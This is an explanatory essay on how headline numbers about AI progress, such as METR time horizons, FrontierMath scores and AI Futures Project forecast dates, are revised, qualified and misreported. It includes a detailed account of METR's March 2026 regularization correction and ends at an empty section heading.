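# Correcting published forecasts and headline numbers about AI progress

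## What are the headline numbers of AI progress, and in what ways do they change?

Research groups measure and forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) in many ways, but the public mostly sees single figures, such as how long a task a model can complete, its score on a hard test or the year a forecaster expects machines to outdo human researchers. A headline number is the one figure or date that people know and quote from a study, tracker or forecast. In 2026 alone, publishers changed headline numbers by fixing a calculation, replacing a set of test tasks and moving a forecast date by about three years. A revision is any published change to a headline number, whatever the reason.

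The best-known measurement comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. According to The Indian Express, it is funded mainly by private philanthropy and accepts free computing credits, but no money, from the big AI companies. METR publishes models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that METR predicts the model will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report in The Information, put GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, at about one human work week and gave a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. Those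 figures are third-hand and rounded, so they indicate little more than the scale.

The test score comes from FrontierMath, which is run by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, with OpenAI's support. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, ranging from undergraduate level to research level (Tier 4). On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported a score of 97.6% on the hardest version. The test is now saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to 100% for it to tell them apart. A later model can beat Astra by at most 2.4 points, however much better it is at mathematics.

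The forecast date is the year in *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published in 2025. It depicted AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027 (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026 that they all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

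Many people act on these figures, or at least argue from them. The Indian Express describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors poring over METR's chart, and OpenAI and Anthropic competing for the higher score. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer, recommends the chart to any policymaker with time for only one indicator, and calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Even Witkin, who argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart shows almost nothing of substance, acknowledges its reach, citing a Google DeepMind engineer who called it many people's first introduction to the idea that AI will matter. The forecast date also reaches general readers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported the AI Futures Project's new date within the month.

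METR's number is also an input to the forecast, so a change to it can move the forecast date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their original model used time horizons to predict when AI would automate coding. They say the method has "huge weaknesses", chiefly that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to automated coding, or whether any finite one would. They have since added other methods.

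### How METR obtains a time horizon

To measure the length of a task, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do it as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. These professionals have about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

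The model then attempts each task six times. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. For example, a hypothetical model that succeeds at 70% of one-hour tasks and 30% of eight-hour tasks would have a time horizon of about 2 hours 50 minutes, which is halfway between one hour and eight on a scale where each equal step doubles the length.

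The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, though people often take it for the time an AI can work on its own. On tasks they complete, AI agents typically finish several times faster than a human. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

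### What the range covers

In a note for METR, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors gave Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of late 2025, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. This is a point estimate, the method's single best value, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR repeatedly draws random samples from its tasks, refits the curve each time, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The interval therefore reflects uncertainty about which tasks happened to be selected. He wrote that he had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

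The range widens as models solve more of a test's tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Lee (2026) found a point estimate of 12 hours and an interval from 5 to 66 hours in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. To estimate the limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration in those months might be real or a statistical artifact.

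A confidence interval leaves out any error that the method does not model, and several such errors apply here. According to the METR note, different conventions for timing the humans could shift the horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. In the January 2026 task suite, METR (2026) timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. The kind of work matters far more, since METR found horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. An interval also does not account for mistakes in the code that produces it.

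Estimates also differ between benchmarks and real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critical essay of November 2026, used company data to estimate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Estimates from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. The exact multiples are unreliable because the essay adjusts the OpenAI figure and extrapolates the benchmark estimates from a different index. But even a third of that gap would exceed the distance from Opus 4.5's point estimate to the top of its interval.

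### One forecast, two dates

Forecasts have a trap of their own. A forecaster who is honest about uncertainty holds a spread of probabilities over many years, and there is more than one way to boil the spread down to a date. The median is the date with a 50% chance that the event has happened by then. The mode is the single most likely date. Here is an invented forecast for some AI milestone:

| Year | Chance that it happens in that year | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
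|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 13% | 31% |
| 2029 | 11% | 42% |
| 2030 | 10% | 52% |
| 2031 | 8% | 60% |
| 2032 | 7% | 67% |
| 2033 | 5% | 72% |

The remaining 28% is spread thinly over later years and "never". The mode of this forecast is 2027 and its median is 2030. The forecaster who gives 2027 as the most likely year also thinks there is an 82% chance that it won't happen that year. Someone who reads "2027" in a headline and hears "2030" in an interview will conclude that the forecast has slipped three years, when the forecaster has not changed their mind. A detailed scenario makes this mix-up easy, because the story has to put the event in one year.

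### Four kinds of revision

A correction is a revision that fixes a mistake in an earlier number. On 3 March 2026, for example, METR noted on its chart page that it had corrected a "regularization mistake" in its measurements. The old number was wrong when it was published, so the revision doesn't reflect any change in the world. Work that relied on the old value should be redone, and other figures from the same calculation may also be wrong.

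A re-estimation updates a number because the data, the test or the method has changed, even though the earlier number contained no mistake. METR did this in January 2026 when it moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The old and new values measure slightly different things, so the difference between them should not be read as progress. METR warned that it could not compare growth rates between the two versions over the whole period because it had not re-estimated models from before 2023. Press reports can confuse the versions. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributed a doubling time of four months to METR's "original plot", but the original, from March 2025, had a doubling time of about seven months.

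Re-estimation can even reverse the direction of an effect. The Indian Express reports that software developers in a 2025 METR trial were 19% slower with AI tools, and that in a follow-up METR estimated the effect was "now probably" a speedup of about 20%. The word "now" suggests that the new figure describes a later period rather than correcting the first, and METR did not claim that its first trial was flawed.

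A forecast update is a revision that a forecaster makes because new evidence or argument has changed their belief. For example, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) announced in April that Kokotajlo's median for AI that automates coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A reader may infer that the forecaster has learned something, and that the old date may have been reasonable on the old evidence. It is harder to say how much they learned about AI, because the listed reasons include the switch to METR's re-estimated series as well as results for new models, so part of the move came from a change in measurement.

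Updates are easier to judge when the forecaster has published a range. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a 2026 blog post, looks back on a forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of that year. The forecast had a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. When Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, the range showed how little growth the forecast had allowed for in the remaining ten months.

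To withdraw, or retract, a number or recommendation is to tell people to stop relying on it. If the maintainer of a test withdraws last year's scores without replacing them, readers should treat the true values as unknown, not assume they are lower. In May 2026, Epoch AI came close to withdrawing its FrontierMath scores. It announced that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and promised updated scores later, but it did not tell readers to disregard the existing ones.

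### Why the kind matters

A forecaster might move a date from 2028 to 2030 to fix a spreadsheet error or because AI progress was slow over the past year. The two revisions look the same on a chart, but readers should respond to them very differently. If the cause was an error, the evidence already supported 2030, so readers should trust the source a little less, and other forecasters have no reason to change their dates unless they copied the spreadsheet. If the cause was slow progress, 2028 was a reasonable estimate at the time, but readers should now change their view of AI, and other forecasters should probably push their dates back too.

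Some changes are harder to classify. In November 2026 Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher went from about 2030 to 2027, according to a statement reproduced in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter essay. The main cause was a METR report estimating that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. The change looks like a forecast update, but Lifland and colleagues also discuss why their model was wrong. Even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of so large an AI-driven speedup by that month. By "wrong" they mean that the model fitted the world badly, though they also allowed for arithmetic errors, since they had published in a hurry.

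The newsletter essay suggests instead that many of the people now changing their dates were catching up with evidence they should have used months before. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this is right, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the METR report, according to Mother Jones. If someone later finds an error in the November modelling and the date moves back to 2029, the chart will look the same as if AI progress had slowed.

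Only the publisher can tell readers which of these has happened. What are its obligations to them when it first publishes a number, and when that number later changes?

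## What does it cost to publish a number without its qualifications?

Publishers usually state a number's qualifications somewhere, but people shorten the claim each time they repeat it, first in the publisher's own blog post and then in charts, newsletters and news stories. A paper can report a time horizon with a success rate and an interval, and a general reader can end up seeing only a claim about how good AI is.

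Sometimes the publisher is the first to drop the qualifications. *The latest AI scaling graph*, a 2025 essay by Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, accuses METR of this. Marcus and Davis thought METR's technical paper on time horizons was mostly written responsibly. It discussed whether its test tasks represented real software engineering, and it made no claim about tasks in general. But METR's blog and tweets, they wrote, "dropped the careful qualifications" and claimed far more than the study supported.

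Other people stretched the result further. Marcus and Davis cite a prediction that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks longer than an hour. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* is much more favorable to METR's method but describes a similar misreading. Many people took the study as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years. The study had little to do with that and, if anything, counted against the most aggressive forecasts.

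Marcus and Davis complained partly about lost caveats, but they also thought the measure itself was arbitrary, an objection that no footnote in a tweet would have answered. METR put GPT-4 at four minutes. Marcus and Davis argued that one could assemble a reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering tasks averaging 30 seconds, and another averaging 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of either set right.

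News stories simplify the number further. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months, but the doubling was in the length of the tasks. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the time-horizon paper, warned in his note for METR that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways.

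Reports also tend to omit the success rate. The newsletter Natural 20 wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 could "reliably" complete tasks that took experts over five hours, but that figure was for 50% success. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that at 80% success the horizon dropped to 27 minutes. Someone who took "reliably" to mean 80% success and planned work around it would overestimate the length of task the model could handle by a factor of more than ten.

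Even when a report keeps the interval, readers may not understand it. The Decoder passed on METR's explanation that the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 was probably noise from limited test data. For the next model, Opus 4.6, Natural 20 reported METR's figures at the time, 14.5 hours with an interval reaching 98 hours, and used the 98 to make the result sound more alarming.

Even a careful author's warnings can be left out elsewhere on the same website. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as before, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) used the figure to estimate the increase in an Anthropic researcher's overall output, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled that output. He opened by saying that this was his opinion, that others at METR disagreed,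 and that Claude had checked the math but no other person had. The one-paragraph summary in METR's *Notes*, where many readers will first see the claim, mentions the modelling assumptions but not the disagreement or the lack of a check by a second person.

### Two scores in one announcement

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored 25% on FrontierMath. Soon afterwards it reported that a smaller model, o3-mini, solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt when it used a Python tool and high reasoning effort. In its own test of o3-mini at high effort, Epoch AI got 11%.

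Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, later pointed out that each of OpenAI's two announcements had contained two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. The higher scores became the headline numbers. Epoch did not know how OpenAI had obtained them, but Glazer listed possible explanations: extreme amounts of computing, tools, a better scaffold (the software that steers a model through a long task) and majority voting among many answers. He was fairly sure that no member of the public could get such high scores from the model.

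Both numbers could be right. Someone deciding whether to use o3-mini for mathematics needed the 11%, and someone asking what the technology could do at great expense needed the 32%. The missing qualification was the conditions of the run, which can matter more than any statistical interval. The two runs may also have covered different problems, since Epoch suggested its use of the full set as another possible cause of the gap.

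Glazer himself misjudged the 25%, expecting o3 to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People with a background in competition mathematics then tried the public o3-mini, whose best score was similar, and found it nowhere near that level. Part of the reason was that FrontierMath accepts only answers that are easy to check, such as a number or a matrix, while the Olympiad requires proofs. So a full account of the computing behind the 25% would have removed some of the confusion, but probably not all.

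### METR's study of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic to find out whether Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's AI research. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw test results for unreleased models. The report came out on 5 November with two main numbers, which the newsletter thezvi quotes at length.

METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would "not be surprised" if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. A separate measurement used the AECI, an index Anthropic builds from many test scores. Since October 2025 the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

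The confidence interval assumes that METR has fitted the right kind of trend, while the wider range is METR's judgment. The philosopher Toby Ord argues, according to Luisa Rodriguez in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast, which is outside the confidence interval but inside the wider range. When thezvi summarised the wider range as "CI ~1.3x-3x", the summary mislabelled it as a confidence interval.

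Readers can't check either range properly. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from a report of about 100 pages. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The Spanish-language site Infobae reported METR's view that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than it ideally should.

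News outlets treated the ranges differently. KSL ran the same story as ETV Bharat, under the title *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Other versions appeared in CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* and *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* by Thomas, a French technology writer.

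| Report | Speed of progress compared with before | Range beside the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Infobae | about 2 times; 1.9 on the index | 1.3 to 3; 1.5 to 2.8 |
| thezvi | about 2 times; 1.9 on the index | 1.3 to 3; 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Rodriguez | about 2 times | 1.3 to 3 |
| The Indian Express | about 2 times; 1.9 on the index | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Thomas | 1.9 on the index | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| KSL | about 2 times | none |
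| CNA | 1.9 on the index | none |

Seven reports are too few to measure anything, but they preserved the range better than one might expect, and better than they preserved the meaning of the number. A summary line at the top of the KSL story says Anthropic is "accelerating AI development twice as fast as last year", which turns a doubled speed into a doubled acceleration. Newsroom America said the study claimed that AI might be speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of two, but METR attributed only about 80% of the extra speed to AI and called that share very uncertain.

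The largest number came from the weakest evidence, informal Slack polls in which Anthropic employees estimated that their productivity with the newest internal model was around 12 times what it would be without AI. Infobae reported that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because individual gains don't translate into the same speedup for a whole company. The Indian Express listed the figure among its key takeaways, under "productivity boost". It said the polls were informal but left out METR's low opinion of them.

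Thomas gave readers the most useful advice, which was to ask what has doubled. He explained that if an index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, its rate of increase has doubled, but nobody can work out from this how much time each team saves or when the next Claude will come out.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A publisher might leave out the range for fear of looking unsure. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust. They ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Participants read a short text containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw the figure alone, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a statement that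 the true value might be higher or lower.

People noticed the uncertainty and rated the figures as less certain. Their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly when the uncertainty was stated in words, and even less when it was given as a numerical range.

Other experiments suggest that the kind of uncertainty matters. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, showed 1,174 Americans statements about future sea-level rise. Adding a best and a worst case to the prediction increased trust in the scientists. The gain disappeared when the statement also said that storm surges made the full extent of the damage impossible to predict. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, found that error ranges generally did no harm or helped, while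 open disagreement among experts tended to reduce trust.

This evidence suggests that printing METR's "1.3 to 3" should reduce readers' trust very little. The loss of trust from its admission that it may have missed important bottlenecks is harder to bound, and Kwa's remark that his colleagues disagree with him is the kind of disclosure that reduces trust most. But the participants mostly read one short text about a familiar kind of statistic, with nothing at stake. None of the experiments tested investors or ministers reading about AI, who may react differently.

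Maximising trust is also a mistake if it leads people to rely on a bad number. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012), participants decided each night whether to pay for salting the roads against ice. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a predicted temperature, and they lost less trust when the forecasts turned out to be poor.

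### What a later correction can repair

Readers may keep relying on a bare number even after it is corrected. Psychologists call this reliance on corrected information the continued influence effect. In an experiment described in *Sources of the continued influence effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994), participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. They learned early on that a closet contained paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet was empty. When the researchers asked why there was so much smoke, many participants still mentioned the paint, including people who remembered the correction.

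Estimates of how much misinformation still influences people after a correction differ widely. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) pooled 52 samples with 6,878 people and found that, after a correction, people who had seen the misinformation still differed from people who never saw it by 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations, a large effect. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 people and found a correlation of only −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. Corrections clearly work to some extent, but the estimate of how much influence remains depends heavily on which studies one counts and how.

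The conditions Walter and Tukachinsky identified are probably more useful here than either average. Corrections worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, and when the correction came late. All three conditions apply to a well-known chart. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original claim, so publishers have a reason to issue their own.

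The evidence from science publishing concerns written records, which writers can check instead of relying on memory. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722 of them (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Some of the citations may have been for something harmless, and some were probably written before the retraction. Even so, publishing a withdrawal notice is evidently not enough to ensure that later citations of a number mention the withdrawal.

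These studies apply only partly to AI tracking, because most of the experiments used false stories about causes rather than revised estimates. If a time horizon is revised from 14 hours to 12, a reader who remembers "about half a day" still has an accurate picture.

### Who pays

Missing qualifications do the most harm when readers act on a number that is near a threshold. Anthropic had promised serious security measures by the time its AI sped up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, its public risk report gave the speedup as "less than a factor of 2". According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. The published statement was literally true, but a reader could take it to mean 1.2, and METR judged that the report understated the acceleration.

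A figure of "about 2" has the opposite problem, since its range of 1.3 to 3 leaves open whether Anthropic had reached its threshold. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold, partly because of what it expects from its next models.

A number published without its range can mislead forecasters who put it into their own models. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone is two years away at the old pace. If progress is now twice as fast, the milestone is 12 months away, but it is about 18 months away at 1.3 times the old pace and 8 months away at 3 times. With only the "2", the forecaster's result looks far more exact than it is, and so does any work that relies on it. Errors in extending a trend can be larger still. In his note for METR, Kwa observed that changing a single parameter in the AI Futures Project's model, which sets how the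 difficulty of each further doubling changes, can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

Converting one measure to another makes this worse. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated Mythos's 50% horizon at around 40 hours from its score on a capability index. He added that the longest task in METR's benchmark was 30 hours, so the estimate was above the benchmark's range. Another calculation from an index score gave 87 hours for the same model. Either number could appear in a chart as "Mythos's time horizon", although METR had measured neither.

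The publisher loses credibility, often because of claims that other people made. Marcus and Davis direct much of their scorn at Twitter users, but the title of their essay is about METR's graph. METR has more to lose than most publishers because the Anthropic evidence is redacted, so the figure of 2 rests mainly on METR's reputation.

### The case for a bare number

Some people have to decide today and can't use a list of caveats. The economist Charles Manski tells a story in which an adviser offered President Lyndon Johnson a range for a forecast and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle." A policymaker with ten minutes for AI may well remember "twice as fast" and ignore a paragraph that begins with redactions. If everyone else in the debate offers single numbers, the careful group may drop out of it.

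The response to METR's report is some evidence against this, because the report was heavily hedged and still changed minds. Rodriguez reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected much less speedup this year, said he had been seriously wrong and called the report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. But specialists like Greenblatt read such reports for a living, so their reaction is weak evidence of how ministers or investors would respond.

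Delay is more plausibly a real drawback. While METR was working, the public had only the companies' own figures, such as Anthropic's "less than a factor of 2", and waiting for better evidence would have prolonged that. Kwa openly acknowledges the same tradeoff in the original time-horizon study. Creating tasks and paying people to do them was so expensive that the team did only the work needed to establish a sufficiently robust result. A more thorough paper would have come out later, in a field where a few months can bring a new leading model.

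Publishers can often avoid the delay by stating in one sentence how weak the evidence is. METR (2026) did so in February with the follow-up to its trial of software developers. The original trial found a 19% slowdown, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. For the follow-up, METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and its time records were unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. It published anyway, said that developers were likely getting more of a speedup than before, and called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

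Brevity isn't much of an excuse for leaving out qualifications either. METR ended the title of its November update with "and are getting harder to measure", and Newsroom America fit a qualification into a headline, reporting that AI gains continue on verifiable tasks "but lag on judgment".

### A precise number for the wrong thing

Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) that a publisher can state the range, the success rate and the test conditions and still mislead people about what they want to know. His argument rests on the comparison behind the 9-minute and 16-minute estimates for research tasks at Google and OpenAI. He thinks METR's charts may be "narrowly correct" about the benchmark but wrong about the real world, because tests that a computer can grade favor clear-cut tasks over the messy ones found in real research.

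In September, OpenAI began publishing how often its agents complete real research tasks of various lengths. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* covers the November update, which reported that in October agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human intervention. Success also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing software for running models. A single time-horizon figure would hide most of this variation.

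Extending the line through the 46% and 35% figures gives a 50% horizon at OpenAI of a little over two hours. The rounded, third-hand figure for GPT-6 Astra on METR's benchmark was a work week. The gap is therefore wide at 50% success as well as at the 80% that Naam emphasises.

Some of the gap comes from whose time is measured. METR times generally skilled professionals, and an expert who already knows the project can be much faster, by up to ten times according to an estimate Naam mentions. If the full factor of ten applied, his gap of 33 times for OpenAI would shrink to about 3, and his 41 for Google to about 4. Errors of that size would still be serious for anyone deciding what to delegate.

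METR concedes much of this. Kwa wrote that METR's tasks are better defined and need less background knowledge than real work, and that companies train their models on the kind of task that a computer can grade. METR says its researchers found in March 2026 that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. METR's November update also included tasks that need judgment. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

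Kwa still defends the trend. He wrote that the long-run doubling time was the important result, and that the exact horizon of any particular model mattered much less. If Naam's gap is constant, its size does little to weaken that position. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November, real work would lag the benchmark by about a year and a half. A growing gap would undermine the trend too, and Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

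OpenAI's figures give a different impression at lower success rates. In March, agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long, so at that level of success the horizon had more than doubled in seven months. Whether real-world ability is keeping pace with the benchmark therefore depends on the success rate chosen, and Naam's 16-minute figure is as incomplete without its 80% success rate as METR's figures are without their 50% rate.

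## How was a calculation error in METR's time-horizon series corrected?

On 20 February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart with a 50% time horizon of about 14.5 hours, the longest it had published. Eleven days later, METR fixed a mistake in how it fits a success curve to each model's results. The fix lowered the model's time horizon to 11 hours 59 minutes without any new tests.

### The curve METR fits

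Alexander Barry explains the curve in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a note that METR published on 20 March. METR estimates two numbers separately for each model. One is h, the 50% horizon. The other is a slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is simplest in terms of odds, the ratio of successes to failures, so that an 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. For a task of length t:

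odds of success = (h / t)^slope

A task of length h has odds of 1, or a 50% chance. Written as a probability, the same formula is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length: 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ln h − ln t))). Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/slope)

For 80% success, the bracket equals 1/4. Opus 4.6 has an h of 719 minutes, which is 10.3 times the 80% horizon of about 70 minutes implied by figures in Barry's note. The odds at 80% success are 4 to 1, so 10.3 raised to the power of the slope must equal 4, which makes the slope about 0.6. At that slope, the odds of success fall by about a third each time the task doubles in length.

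The whole curve is determined by two numbers, so it also gives predictions for task lengths at which METR has few tasks or none. For Opus 4.6, the predicted success rate at 30 hours, about the length of the longest task in the suite, is still 37%. The 20% horizon is about 123 hours, about four times the length of that task.

Kwa had warned about this in his January note for METR (2026). He wrote that the 20% and 80% horizons are not fully independent of the 50% horizon, because the curve has too few parameters to fit its two ends separately. If a model improves on very hard tasks, its 80% horizon can even fall. Kwa thought a more flexible curve would be better, but METR had not used one, partly because the 80% horizon was an afterthought and partly because it wanted its methods to be easy to understand.

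### A penalty on steep slopes

METR meant to choose the h and the slope that made a model's actual passes and failures most probable. Until 3 March its code used a slightly different criterion, which penalized curves for being steep. It multiplied a score for how well the curve fitted the results by 10, then subtracted the square of the slope.

Statisticians call this regularization and often use it to stop a curve from fitting noise. Barry says pulling the slopes towards zero was not well motivated here. METR's code still contains the penalty, but the multiplier is now 100,000 instead of 10, so the penalty no longer has any practical effect.

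The penalty made every curve slightly too flat. Flattening a curve leaves it roughly in place in the middle, where the data constrain it most, but shifts both ends. A strong model succeeds more than half the time in that middle region, so its 50% point lies among longer tasks, and flattening the curve moves that point to even longer ones. A weak model's 50% point lies among shorter tasks, so flattening moves it to even shorter ones.

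Take two invented models. The strong one succeeds at two-thirds of two-hour tasks, and the weak one succeeds at a third of eight-minute tasks. Suppose that those success rates stay fixed while a penalty flattens the slope from 1 to 0.8:

| | Slope 1 (correct) | Slope 0.8 (too flat) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model, 50% horizon | 4 h | 4 h 45 min |
| Strong model, 80% horizon | 1 h | 50 min |
| Weak model, 50% horizon | 4 min | 3 min 22 s |
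| Weak model, 80% horizon | 1 min | 36 s |

Barry reports the same pattern in METR's series. The penalty had raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak ones, and generally lowered 80% horizons, with a larger effect on earlier models. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The sizes in the table are only illustrative, because a curve fitted to real results does not stay fixed at exactly one point.

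### What METR told its readers

The first 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon was six to nearly 98 hours, according to the news site Aigazine. By 5 March, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was using the corrected interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The correction lowered the point estimate by 17% and the top of the interval by a third. Most of the new interval is still above 16 hours, and METR has said since May that its measurements beyond that level are unreliable.

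On its chart page, METR noted the correction only in a one-line entry on 3 March about a "regularization mistake". The entry did not give the size or direction of the changes or mention Opus 4.6. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February also lists "a modelling error correction", apparently with a link to a post on X, so the entry was probably not the only announcement. Barry's note followed 17 days after the fix, with the formula for the penalty, an account of its effects and a chart comparing old and new values for every model.

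METR handled the correction well. It fixed the number within two weeks of publishing it, acknowledged the mistake, and recalculated the whole series, although Opus 4.6 was the value under discussion. It then looked for other problems. Barry wrote that finding one clear mistake naturally raises the concern that there are others, and he published a long list of alternative calculations, most of which lowered METR's best-known recent result. Kinniment and colleagues included a section of robustness checks and an appendix on time-horizon diagnostics in the November update.

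Someone who looked only at the chart would have missed nearly all of this. Its axis is logarithmic, so the fall from 14.5 hours to 12 appears as about a quarter of one doubling, a shift few people would notice. The page lets readers switch to the results from METR's older, smaller task suite, but it does not show the current series as it stood before 3 March. A reader who remembered 14.5 hours and now saw 12 would have had to find the list of updates, guess that "regularization" explained the difference, and wait until 20 March to learn how large the effect was.

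The old number also continued to appear after the correction. Lee's 2 April article gives METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, but later quotes METR's Joel Becker, from a podcast interview, putting it at "I think, 14 and a half hours". Becker may have given the interview before the correction, but the article doesn't explain the difference. METR's own page is also inconsistent about GPT-5. Its answers to common questions give a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, while Lee's figure from the chart was 3 hours. The lower figure is probably left over from the older task suite.

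### How firm is the corrected number?

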